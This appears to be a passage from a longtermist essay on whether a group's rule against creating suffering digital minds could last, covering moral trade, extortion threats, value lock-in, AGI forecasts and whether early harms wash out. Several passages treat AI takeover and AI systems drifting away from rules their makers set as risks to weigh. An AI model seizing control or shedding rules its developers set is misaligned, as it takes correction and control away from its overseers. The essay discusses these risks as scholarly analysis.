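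If settlers kept whatever they reached, the group would have to enter a race in which caution about suffering is a disadvantage. If stars were auctioned instead, the group might get more of them than its wealth suggests. Most people care more about the next fifty years than about a star 50,000 light years away, so a patient group could spend less than others on the present and buy distant stars that few people bid for.

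A negotiated scheme could make the rule against suffering minds a condition of owning stars, which would be more useful to the group than extra stars. The condition would have to be in place before the launch, and the AI on each craft would have to enforce it, because distant colonies govern themselves. Without this condition, defence dominance would protect owners who ignore the rule just as it protects the group, and nobody could invade a galaxy to free the suffering minds in it.

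### Advantages that grow

A share of power could also change in a predictable direction. Some effects grow because each advantage makes the next one more likely, as when a bloc of states that is slightly ahead attracts allies, whose support attracts others. A government's advantage grows in the same way if it uses each period of security to make the next one longer.

In this example, two blocs would each have half the world's power without the group's work, and only one of them keeps the rule. The work raises that bloc's share by one percentage point, to 51 per cent. The table shows the gain over time if it shrinks by 10 per cent each decade, stays the same, or grows by 10 per cent each decade.

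| Decades later | Gain that shrinks (points) | Gain that stays the same (points) | Gain that grows (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 1 | 45 |

Two decades after the last row, the growing gain would reach its ceiling of 50 points, and the bloc that keeps the rule would have all the power because of an effect too small to notice in the first decade.

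But the same process magnifies every other influence too. If a crisis in the tenth decade costs the bloc three points, its lead of 2.6 points becomes a deficit of 0.4, which then grows until the bloc has no power left. Without the group, the deficit would have been three points and the bloc would have collapsed about two centuries sooner. The rule disappears in both cases, so the effect of the group's work washes out.

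The group therefore changes the final outcome only if later shocks are small enough for its one point to be decisive. Suppose those shocks, measured as if they had all come at the start, add up to anything from a 20-point loss to a 20-point gain, with every value equally likely. The group's one point then raises the bloc's chance of winning from 50 to 52.5 per cent. This effect lasts, but it is much smaller than the table suggests.

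It is also unclear whether leads tend to grow or shrink. Tomasik notes that states sometimes join whichever power is ahead and sometimes band together against it. Saving is a more dependable way for a share to grow. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought observes that people who care about the future as much as the present will tend to save more, so their share of wealth should rise. If their wealth grew by 2 per cent a year and everyone else's by 1 per cent, savers who began with 1 per cent of the total would own half of it after about 470 years. However, patient people can be selfish or have a misguided ideology, and the most important decisions may come long before saving has raised their share much.

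### What a minority can buy

To help minds outside its own territory, the group has to change what other owners do. Wiblin suggests that a civilisation that wants another to stop doing something could probably achieve this with fewer resources by negotiation or trade than by war.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord describes exchanges between people with different moral views that both sides think make the world better. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling in exchange for Annie no longer littering. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to digital minds. If most owners care little about these minds but could treat them well at low cost, a minority who do care could pay those owners to do so. Superintelligent AI might help by drawing up contracts that nobody can break and by spotting bargains that people would miss.

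The minority must be large enough to cover the cost. By spending everything it had, a group with 5 per cent of world output could compensate everyone else for an extra cost of about 5.3 per cent, while a group with 1 per cent could cover only about 1 per cent. The group would also need to be certain of having that share. After the six double-or-nothing bets, its expected share would be unchanged, but it would have only one chance in 64 of being able to pay. People who hope to prevent suffering through trade should prefer a small, safe share to a gamble on a large one, provided the small one covers the cost.

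A weak side may also be able to bargain with its chance of winning a struggle. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes an imagined contest between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, and gives the bargain for power splits of 50 to 50 and 80 to 20. To take invented numbers, a compromise might keep the forests but prevent the worst suffering in them, giving the ecologists 90 per cent of what they want and the welfarists 70 per cent. If the winner of a fight would take everything, both sides should prefer this compromise when the ecologists' chance of winning is 50 or 80 per cent. At 95 per cent, the ecologists would do better to fight, so the welfarists would have to offer them more.

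Trade works less well when both sides want as many resources as they can get, for uses that don't combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both think worship is what matters but believe in different gods. The group might face a similar problem with owners who want to create as many minds as possible and never feel they have enough. Such owners may be common among those still bidding once everyone else has what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, only about one in 100 of those whose wants never run out will have them. If a handful of people hold all the power, there may be none who care about suffering and can offer the others a trade.

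Distance also limits trade. An offer to Andromeda and the reply would take five million years, so the group would have to make most of its bargains before the settlers left.

### Why concern about suffering attracts threats

Fair trade starts from what each side would have done anyway, whereas a threat is a plan to do something worse than that unless the other side gives in. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many animals unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

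Althaus and Gloor describe this kind of extortion, and a group that offers to pay for an end to suffering makes it easier by revealing what it fears and how much it would pay. If the group would give up 1 per cent of world output to close a factory that uses suffering minds, and a rival could build one for 0.1 per cent, the rival has a reason to build it even if nobody wants what it makes, so the group's payments could cause the kind of suffering they were meant to end.

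The group could protect itself by never paying more than the extra cost of running a factory without suffering minds. Nobody would then profit from building a factory just to close it. But the group would have to know other people's true costs and turn away anyone who asked for more. The policy would deter threats only if people believed the group would stick to it. If someone carried out a threat anyway, the victims would be the minds the group wanted to protect.

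Even rare threats could do great harm. According to Forethought's essay, some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than comparable good ones. If creating suffering took a tenth of the resources that creating happiness does, and suffering counted ten times as much, spending 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats would cancel the good that the other 99 per cent could do. People with good values could also lose most of what they own without anyone carrying out a threat, because they may be less willing to make threats themselves.

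Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they haven't looked deeply into threats. Little public writing exists on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented extortion, or that it would last, but they think people should try hard to prevent threats even if that means giving up other things. The group might do well to spend part of its share on laws against extortion before it pays anyone to change their factories. It might also find allies for those laws among owners who don't care about suffering minds, since anyone who cares about something is vulnerable to threats against it.

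## When values become fixed, and how much changes before then

A stable government, an exact copy of a mind or a permanent share of the stars can preserve only the values that exist when it begins. If the group's rule against suffering minds has disappeared by then, other values will last instead. The group therefore needs values to become fixed while it still has some influence. If they become fixed ten thousand years from now, that may be no better for the group than if they never do.

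### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in most carefully, in *AGI and Lock-in*. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial probability. Human extinction fits this definition. So would many independent waves of settlers leaving in different directions, if that made worldwide coordination permanently impossible.

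Their main concern is global value lock-in. Before it, powerful actors might come to hold many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. A lock-in needn't be permanent, so one that ended after a billion years when aliens arrived would still count. Their definition uses the probabilities that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, treating only things like the weather as random. People could therefore live through a lock-in without noticing it, or announce one that hadn't happened.

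Toby Ord's *The Precipice* uses a simpler definition, under which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues reject it because it depends on who could make the change. Suppose AI judges have the legal power to repeal the group's rule at any time, but their makers gave them no wish to. Change is then clearly unlikely, but it is hard to say whether it is possible.

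In Forethought's essay, MacAskill also complains that the word "lock-in" suggests a trap nobody can leave, while many of the cases he worries about involve rulers who could change things but never do. He sees problems with defining it as a state that will probably persist, too. A strict version would leave out a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. Even a loose version might leave out a world where the United States, rather than China, became dominant after superintelligence and its system of government then changed beyond recognition, although which country won might still affect how well things went. He thinks the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is the best available, but that it amounts to a high degree of predictable path dependence, with no clear line between "notable" and ordinary uncertainty. He therefore prefers to talk about persistent path dependence and its three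 conditions.

The date that matters to the group is when powerful agents become unlikely to change their attitude toward suffering minds. Other values might become fixed much earlier or later.

### How much influence is left at each date

Suppose, as in Schwitzgebel's donor example, that the group's influence halves every century, and that lock-in preserves whatever remains. If lock-in comes in 20 years, 87 per cent remains. If it comes in 200 years, 25 per cent remains, and after 1,000 years only 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of lock-in in 20 years, a 30 per cent chance of lock-in in 200 years and a 40 per cent chance that it never happens. The share of the group's influence that we should expect to last is

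0.3 × 87% + 0.3 × 25% + 0.4 × 0% ≈ 34%.

If the group's work initially made the world five percentage points more likely to keep the rule, it would make the world about 1.7 points more likely to keep it in the long run. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Share expected to last |
|---|---|
| No change | 34% |
| The 40% for "never" goes to lock-in in 1,000 years | 34% |
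| The 40% for "never" goes to lock-in in 200 years | 44% |
| The 40% for "never" goes to lock-in in 20 years | 68% |
| The 30% for lock-in in 20 years goes to "never" | 7.5% |
| The 30% for lock-in in 200 years goes to "never" | 26% |
| Influence halves every 25 years | 17% |
| Influence halves every 1,000 years | 56% |

Becoming certain that lock-in would happen eventually, but only after 1,000 years, would add 0.04 percentage points to the total. Ruling out lock-in in the next 20 years would cut the total by more than three-quarters.

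The date matters this much only because influence fades quickly in the example. If influence halves every 1,000 years, replacing "never" with lock-in in 1,000 years raises the total from 56 to 76 per cent, so whether lock-in comes at all matters much more. Uncertainty about the rate also makes late lock-in matter more. Suppose we are 90 per cent confident that influence halves every century, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that it halves only every 100,000 years. The expected share left after 1,000 years is then about 10 per cent, and lock-in at that point is worth about a hundred times as much as it would be if we were certain that influence halved every century.

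### Reasons to expect it soon

MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with even odds. The variance falls by a third if events this century move the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction. The expected variance also falls by a third if there is a one in three chance that events this century settle the outcome and a two in three chance that they leave the odds even.

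Either reading leaves most of the uncertainty for later centuries, so his estimate is more modest than a prediction that values will be fixed by 2100. He presents it as his own view. It also concerns the overall value of the future, whereas people who care mainly about suffering would want to know the chance of the worst outcomes, which might change by much more or much less.

Part of his reasoning is that AGI will probably arrive this century and set off explosive growth. He also thinks that people who can hold on to power usually try to, and he gives the example of Elizabeth I, who executed Catholics and outlawed their Mass a few years after Mary I had burned Protestants. Ideology would add to the temptation, because a liberal government might think it reckless to risk a future fascist takeover, and a fascist government would feel the same about liberals.

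Leaders may also want stability in order to survive. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI systems could think much faster than people, and so speed up inventions, wars and shifts of power. If such events came a hundred times as fast, someone with 40 years left to live would see as much upheaval as 4,000 years used to bring. To stay safe and in office until old age, leaders might have to make their societies far more stable than any society has been. Once they had paid for inspectors and enforceable treaties, making these arrangements last much longer might cost little extra, particularly in a very rich society.

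MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" could then keep such leaders in power for a very long time, since each period of security helps them to gain a longer one. Suppose a government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving its first ten years, and during each period it secures the same chance of surviving another period twice as long. It would have a 17 per cent chance of surviving seventeen periods, which total more than a million years, and about a 6 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. If its chance of survival stayed at 90 per cent per decade, it would have a 0.003 per cent chance of reaching even 1,000 years.

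These figures depend on the doubling never stopping. If the government couldn't make itself secure for more than 640 years at a time, it would almost certainly be gone within 100,000 years.

A gradual process also means there may be no single date to put into the calculation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that leaders who weren't sure what they valued could first make society stable in other ways, then grow more confident over several centuries until they were very unlikely to change their minds. The group would then have two deadlines, because its rule would have to reach whoever became secure and then survive inside that government until its values settled.

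### Fast change before an early lock-in

The 87 per cent in the example is based on the assumption that the next 20 years will bring 20 years' worth of change. MacAskill thinks they could bring far more. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked listeners to imagine a century of technological progress packed into a decade. If the century after 1925 had gone by that fast, about three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima. The collapse of empires and the rise and fall of communism would have fitted into those ten years.

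If the group's influence fades with the amount of change, and one of the next two decades contains a century's worth of change, then 47 per cent of that influence is left after 20 years, instead of 87 per cent. If lock-in came in 200 years, the same fast decade would leave about 13 per cent. Across both cases, the expected total would fall from 34 to 18 per cent.

Influence might not fade this fast, because MacAskill also says that human decisions and institutions wouldn't speed up to match. A treaty that governments revise once in a generation might keep its wording through a decade of rapid change. But the AI systems that interpret it, and the kinds of minds it has to cover, might change completely in that time.

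### Reasons to expect it late or never

Tomasik expects values to change enormously before any of them become permanent. He thinks medieval peasants might already be horrified by today's irreligion and equality between men and women. He argues from a version of the Copernican principle, the idea that we shouldn't assume we occupy a special place. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years, so it would be very surprising if 21st-century values happened to be the ones that lasted for billions more. He compares expecting this to believing you are the smartest person alive, which is nearly always wrong.

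This is a strong argument against expecting our own values to last. It is weaker against an early lock-in, which might preserve values few people today share, such as those of a dictator or a badly designed AI system. It also gives no way to tell when a special time has arrived. If values become fixed only once, the principle will be wrong for the people alive then, though it will have been right for everyone before them.

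Values might also never become fixed. Tomasik quotes Hanson, who wrote in 2018 that humanity may someday coordinate to stop values drifting, but doubted that we are close enough even to consider it. Finnveden and colleagues think that even a permanently open future would require some stability. Many stable states now seem possible, so they could become permanently very unlikely only if something had stabilised the world enough to keep it out of them.

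### Are we living at the most influential time?

MacAskill was once much more sceptical about early lock-in. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he observed that longtermists tended to put the chance of lock-in this century above 10 per cent, and that many he knew would put it above 30. He set out his objections more fully in *Are We Living At The Hinge Of History?* (2020), where he measured a time's influence by how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it.

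His first objection is that if a trillion trillion people are still to come, and we know nothing else, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion to come, it is one in a hundred million, and evidence would have to multiply the odds about ten million times to raise that to 10 per cent. A randomised trial with a barely significant result multiplies the odds by about three. He doubted that the arguments for an early lock-in, which are informal, were much stronger than such a trial.

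He also called the conclusion "fishy". If a dealer shuffles a pack and then deals every card in perfect order, you should suspect a fake shuffle. Likewise, anyone who concludes that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect their reasoning. He cites Li Si, who urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The resulting dynasty lasted about 15 years. Li Si wasn't entirely wrong, though, since emperors continued to rule China, with interruptions, until 1912.

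MacAskill's second objection is that people's influence over the future has grown over time because their knowledge has grown. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They couldn't have known how long the future might be, and would probably have written rules that ranked people by sex, race and religion. People in 2400 may see the group's definition of a suffering mind as similarly mistaken.

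Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replied that the first objection addresses a different claim. People who call this a decisive time usually mean that humanity might soon die out, while MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will settle the stars. If the size of the future is uncertain, the right starting probability is the average of the chances in each possible future, and most of that average comes from the short futures. With a 10 per cent chance that the present generation is the last, the probability of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least 10^13 times higher than MacAskill's lowest figure.

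That increase matters a great deal for work to prevent extinction, but it helps the group much less. It comes from futures that end soon, where the group's rule can't have a lasting effect. In long futures, MacAskill's low starting probability still applies.

Mogensen also asks how we could be more influential than our ancestors, given that they shaped us. MacAskill's answer depends on treating some ways of shaping people as investment. Spending time to increase the number of impartial altruists counts as investment, but changing a society's values through its religious institutions seems to count as direct spending. Mogensen finds no clear principle behind this distinction. The group's campaign is a borderline case, since it tries both to win a rule now and to persuade the people who will later interpret it.

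The group doesn't need to live at the most influential time. MacAskill noted in 2020 that people living before a lock-in could be very influential if they shaped the values of those alive when it happened. If lock-in is 200 years away, the group keeps a quarter of its influence. MacAskill's main practical conclusion was that altruists should generally invest their resources so that better-informed people can spend them later.

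By 2025 he had changed his mind about much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been comparing two ways of making predictions. One extrapolates broad historical trends and assumes that the present isn't special, and the other looks at how particular mechanisms work. He said the second had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He added that the next five to ten years are unusual because investment in AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He admitted that he hadn't kept formal scores and that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, didn't share many of his views. Nobody has a record of predicting when values stop changing, including people who have predicted progress in AI well.

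### When forecasters expect AGI

Estimates for AGI range from "already here" to the end of the century, partly because definitions differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert forecast was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, while superforecasters said 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by the 50 per cent chance of arrival by 2050 suggests about a 40 per cent chance of AGI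 by then.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than the choice of experts. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The researchers gave 2042 as the date when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

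Some researchers think AGI already exists, if it is defined more loosely as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years.

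The heads of AI laboratories give some of the shortest forecasts for AGI. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, now expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. He has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent.

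Hassabis and Legg have commercial reasons to sound confident, but so far the sceptics have made the larger errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. This is a reason to move the surveys' median dates earlier. It is weaker evidence about the last steps to AGI, which may be harder than the steps so far. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that all have shortened their estimates in recent years and none seems especially reliable.

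### Why an AGI date is not a lock-in date

None of these forecasts is about values or institutions. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists, because building reliable enough AI systems might take longer. Someone powerful would also have to want such an institution, and rivals would have to agree to it or be unable to stop it. Lock-in might also come before AGI. Finnveden and colleagues think AI well below human level in some areas might be enough, and by MacAskill's reasoning a government could reach escape velocity before it had the tools to make its rule permanent.

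The table shows how much of the group's influence would remain if it halved every century from 2026, for three AGI dates and three gaps between AGI and lock-in.

| AGI arrives | Lock-in at once | Lock-in 50 years later | Lock-in 500 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 99% | 70% | 3.1% |
| 2050 | 85% | 60% | 2.6% |
| 2098 | 61% | 43% | 1.9% |

The time between AGI and values becoming fixed matters more than the 70 years between the earliest and latest AGI forecasts. If that gap is 500 years, Hassabis's forecast and the most cautious survey answer imply nearly the same result. But people have put far more effort into forecasting AGI than into forecasting what follows it.

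### Would delay help?

MacAskill recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, because people would otherwise have too little time to think. Whether slowing down would reduce the group's influence depends on what erodes that influence. If technological upheaval erodes it, a century's worth of change has the same effect whether it takes ten years or a hundred, so slowing down makes no difference. If it fades as voters die and officials retire, the group loses about 0.7 per cent of its remaining influence with every year of delay.

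Losing influence may be acceptable, since the group wants less suffering, whoever brings it about. Suppose that if lock-in came soon, the world would have a 25 per cent chance of keeping the rule without the group and a 30 per cent chance with it. A century's delay would cut the group's contribution from 5 points to 2.5. If the extra time for research and argument raised the 25 per cent to 35, the total would be 37.5 per cent, well above 30. If the century instead brought wars and indifference that lowered the 25 per cent to 20, the total would be 22.5 per cent. The delay has to raise the world's chances without the group by more than 2.5 points to make up for the lost influence.

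A delay in which rival powers keep competing is the most likely to fail this test. Selection acts on every generation, so AI systems that copied themselves daily could lose a rule that put them at a slight disadvantage within a couple of years. A delay under stable institutions would be safer. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. If that made the group's influence halve every 1,000 years, 87 per cent would survive a 200-year delay, compared with 25 per cent at the original rate.

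But voters could still repeal the rule, and building such an institution may require some of the same methods as locking in a particular set of values. A faction that seized the institution early would only need to abolish the votes to lock in its own values.

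## Whether early harms would wash out too

A faction that seizes power and locks in its own values influences the future early, just as the group does. If drift, competition, reflection and upheaval would eventually erase the group's rule against suffering minds, they should also erase the faction's regime, the goals of a carelessly designed AI system, and the side effects of any campaign against suffering that goes wrong.

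People often apply the washing-out objection to improvements but not to harms. They doubt that reformers can improve the distant future, yet fear that a dictator or a rogue AI system could ruin it. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, because preventing a lasting harm makes a lasting difference unless something else would have caused the same harm later.

### What a consistent sceptic would protect

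Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses this symmetry to argue against longtermists who work only on existential risks, which threaten to end intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding any such catastrophe. One might defend the rule by saying that nothing else has lasting effects. Forethought considers a strong version of this defence, persistence scepticism, on which the effects of everything short of the end of civilisation wash out, even those of world wars and global dictatorships.

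This version supports only the narrower aim of keeping some civilisation going, not Maxipok. As MacAskill argued, AI systems would probably keep a civilisation going after a takeover, even one that killed every human. A consistent sceptic would therefore have to drop the highest priority that Ord's *The Precipice* gives to aligning AI with human aims. *The standard case for delaying AI* similarly argues that the concern about extinction wasting an astronomically large future applies to an asteroid that destroys all complex life, but not to a takeover by AI systems that could settle other galaxies.

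Sceptics don't always apply the washing-out argument to every early harm. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* expresses hesitation about ranking an extreme concentration of human power alongside an AI takeover, because the effects of what we do often wash out, sometimes within years. If that makes a human dictatorship less worrying in the long run, it should do the same for an AI takeover.

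AI systems can copy their goals exactly, but a human dictator could use the same technology, so a sceptic can't rely on this to argue that AI rule would last where human regimes collapse. The sceptic might also say that an AI civilisation would contain no conscious minds, and so be worth no more than an empty planet. That would be a lasting loss only if the AI systems went millions of years without coming to value conscious minds. Their early values would then have lasted, contrary to the sceptic's view that values never do. Forethought's essay on path dependence adds that if we can judge an AI civilisation worse than a human one, we seem to have no strong reason to refuse to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

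Forethought rejects persistence scepticism, and thinks lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. In one of its examples, new bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control that makes the future 5 per cent worse at all later times. Forethought considers the government the worse option. Someone who expects the control to fade would disagree, and with these numbers the government is the better choice if its control has less than about a one in five chance of being permanent. People who believe that early harms wash out can therefore accept harms they would otherwise refuse.

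The exemption for extinction is also open to doubt. Schwitzgebel's doubts about the direction of distant effects apply to extinction too, and the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) works out what follows if he is right. If a good future and a bad one are equally likely, the expected benefit of preventing a biological catastrophe comes only from saving people alive today. In an existing estimate for a $250 billion health programme, this cuts the life-years at stake from 10^16 to 4 × 10^11, and the programme becomes worse value than the best global health charities on five of six estimates. A 50.1 per cent chance that the future is good would reverse this on most of them. The preprint concludes that if the future's expected value is zero or lower, s-risks are the only existential risks that remain astronomically important. But reducing s-risks usually means changing the quality of a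 civilisation that continues, and persistence sceptics say that kind of influence will fade.

### A lasting harm and a lasting difference

A harm can last even if early work could not have prevented it for good. Suppose that each century, a world with the group's rule has a fixed chance of losing it, and a world that exploits suffering minds has a fixed chance of adopting it. The group's influence is the difference it makes to start in the first kind of world rather than the second. Each century, that difference shrinks by a fraction equal to the sum of the two chances, regardless of which is larger.

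| Chance per century of losing the rule | Chance per century of adopting it | Chance of exploitation in the long run | Difference left after 1,000 years | Difference left after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 31% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 98% | 82% |

In the third row, exploitation never ends once it starts, and every world eventually falls into it. Winning the rule today gives the world an average of a thousand years without exploitation. That is a large benefit, but after 10,000 years the world is almost exactly as it would have been if the group had never existed. Early work matters for very long only in the last row, where both kinds of world are hard to leave.

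So evidence that harms are hard to undo suggests a worse future, but it doesn't show that early work can change that future. For that, the group would also need a way to make its rule hard to undo. But if exploitation tends to end quickly, most worlds will be fairly free of it in the long run, with little help from the group.

### Why harms might last longer

The rule will last only if officials keep remembering why it exists, paying for inspectors and applying it to kinds of mind that its drafters never imagined. As DiGiovanni notes, most of the goals an agent could have are indifferent to suffering, so random changes in values are more likely to reduce concern about suffering than to increase it.

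Large-scale suffering can arise with little ill will. DiGiovanni argues that slaveholders mostly didn't aim to cause suffering, apart from punishments, but allowed it because they gave their victims little or no moral weight. Factory farming grew in a similar way, though hardly anyone wanted the animals to suffer. People killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion a year by 2020.

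MacAskill has drawn hope from the fact that people sometimes do good, but rarely harm, for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept this but think other facts outweigh it. They argue that harm is much easier to cause than benefit. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people on any day, while hardly anyone gets the chance to save as many. Accidents and side effects therefore tend to make things worse. They add that death is permanent, while a good life needs constant supplies of food, shelter and medicine.

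The point about upkeep doesn't carry over neatly to suffering, because a death lasts without maintenance but a mind has to keep running in order to suffer. A factory full of suffering minds stops when its power, repairs or customers fail, and if complex systems are easy to break, so is the factory. Persson and Savulescu allow that ending something bad can be as permanent as ending something good. For people who prioritise suffering, the remaining part of their argument is that agents who favour themselves and those close to them will often harm others for much smaller gains.

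Competition would also prolong the harm unless minds that can't suffer could do the same work at the same cost. DiGiovanni thinks that if such minds are very easy to design, mass suffering among digital workers is unlikely by default. If they aren't, some agents won't make the effort to design them. Researchers could test part of this by training similar systems with and without whatever counts as pain under a theory of consciousness, then comparing their performance, but they would first need a theory they trusted.

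Researchers could help fill in the first two columns of the table by counting how often societies that banned a cruel practice brought it back, and how often societies that allowed one went on to ban it. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of Forethought's argument, pointed to a large economic literature on persistence whose models might be adapted to the far future. The historical results would come from practices whose human victims could often protest, so they might make the outlook for artificial minds seem better than it is.

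There is also a little evidence that drift doesn't always lead towards indifference. In investment-fund experiments by Arike and colleagues, models under pressure drifted further from profit towards low emissions than the other way round. That may only reflect how their developers trained them, but developers will train future AI systems too.

### Cruel rulers

Some harms come from people who want them. Psychologists have found that narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) tend to occur together. DiGiovanni infers that people who enjoy causing suffering may be unusually good at manipulation and unusually keen on power. Forethought's essay on path dependence concludes that someone who ended up ruling the world would therefore be more likely than the average person to do something like torture enemies for entertainment.

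Even a rare trait can be fairly common among rulers. Suppose that one person in a hundred is sadistic, and that a sadist is 20 times as likely as anyone else to become a dictator. About 17 per cent of dictators would then be sadists.

A sadist's harm might also be harder to end than an indifferent ruler's. An indifferent ruler would switch to factories without suffering if they became cheaper or if somebody paid for the change, but a sadist would refuse because he wants the suffering. However, cruelty uses up resources and produces nothing, so it puts a ruler at a disadvantage if he has competitors. For his harm to last, a sadist would need to have no rivals or hold territory they couldn't take. He would also need successors who shared his tastes, unless he could avoid dying. Stalin's terror eased after he died, but an uploaded Stalin might live on and continue it.

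Retribution may be a bigger danger than sadism because it is much more common. Many people believe that those who break fundamental norms deserve to suffer, beyond what deterrence or rehabilitation would require. DiGiovanni points out that this belief appears throughout history, which suggests it could last into the distant future unless people argue against it. A stable government could punish offenders for centuries at a time without any sadists, and its citizens might approve. Threats are another deliberate cause of suffering that doesn't require cruelty.

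It would be hard to measure how cruel rulers are, since diagnoses of dead dictators rely on biographies written by their enemies or admirers. Measuring how long cruel policies outlast the rulers who introduce them would be easier. If most of these policies end within a few years of the ruler's death, the danger lies mainly in technology that removes the need for successors.

### Why harms might fade faster

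Suffering has one great weakness as a lasting state, which is that its victims want it to stop and most other people would prefer it to. If people become extremely rich, even a faint preference might be enough. Forethought gives a formula for the earlier idea that great wealth makes people more altruistic. A person's satisfaction is

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goods. The first term flattens out as spending rises, while the second keeps growing at roughly the same rate. Suppose that f(x) is the natural logarithm of x and g(y) is y ÷ 1,000, so the person cares only slightly about moral goods. They will spend their first 1,000 units of wealth on themselves and everything after that on moral goods. With a million units, that is 99.9 per cent of what they have.

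If most owners were like this, they would have replaced any factory that used suffering minds long ago. Forethought doubts that such spending would go to what is actually good, because people might build endless temples to a favoured god instead. A society's selfish wants can also be endless even if each person's are limited. Someone who only wants to be the richest person alive can stop once they are, but if many people want this, none of them can stop without risking being overtaken. However, ending suffering takes much less agreement than creating the best possible future, and a few owners who mildly dislike suffering could pay for many new factories. Their dislike would have to extend to artificial minds, which it might not.

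Another argument is that beings whose lives are worse than death will end them. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks vast numbers of such lives are very unlikely for this reason, except where someone creates suffering as a threat. This argument assumes that the victims are able to end their lives. Farm animals aren't, and someone who owned his workers would have strong reason to prevent them from doing so. Digital minds might have even less control, because if one deleted itself, its owner could load another copy.

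DiGiovanni lists several trends that could reduce future suffering. Health and life satisfaction have improved, moral concern has widened, and cultivated meat may eventually remove the demand for farmed animals. Digital minds might also be more productive than biological ones and easier to design for happiness. If these trends continue, future people will get rid of familiar causes of suffering without anyone's help today. But the number of animals killed for meat rose about sevenfold in the same half-century that human lives improved so much, so general progress didn't protect those animals from a profitable practice.

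Cultivated meat could provide a useful test. If it became as cheap and good as farmed meat, and people switched to it and then banned factory farms, that would be evidence that harms fade once a substitute costs nothing extra. If people kept buying farmed meat anyway, the faint preference in the argument about wealth would seem too weak to rely on. Neither result would be much evidence about suffering that people think is deserved, because the dislike of suffering may not apply there.

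On present evidence, early harms in general seem about as likely to wash out as early benefits, but this doesn't hold for every kind of harm. Suffering that is only a by-product and has a cheap substitute looks less durable than a rule forbidding it. Suffering that has no cheap substitute, or that a secure ruler wants, looks more durable.

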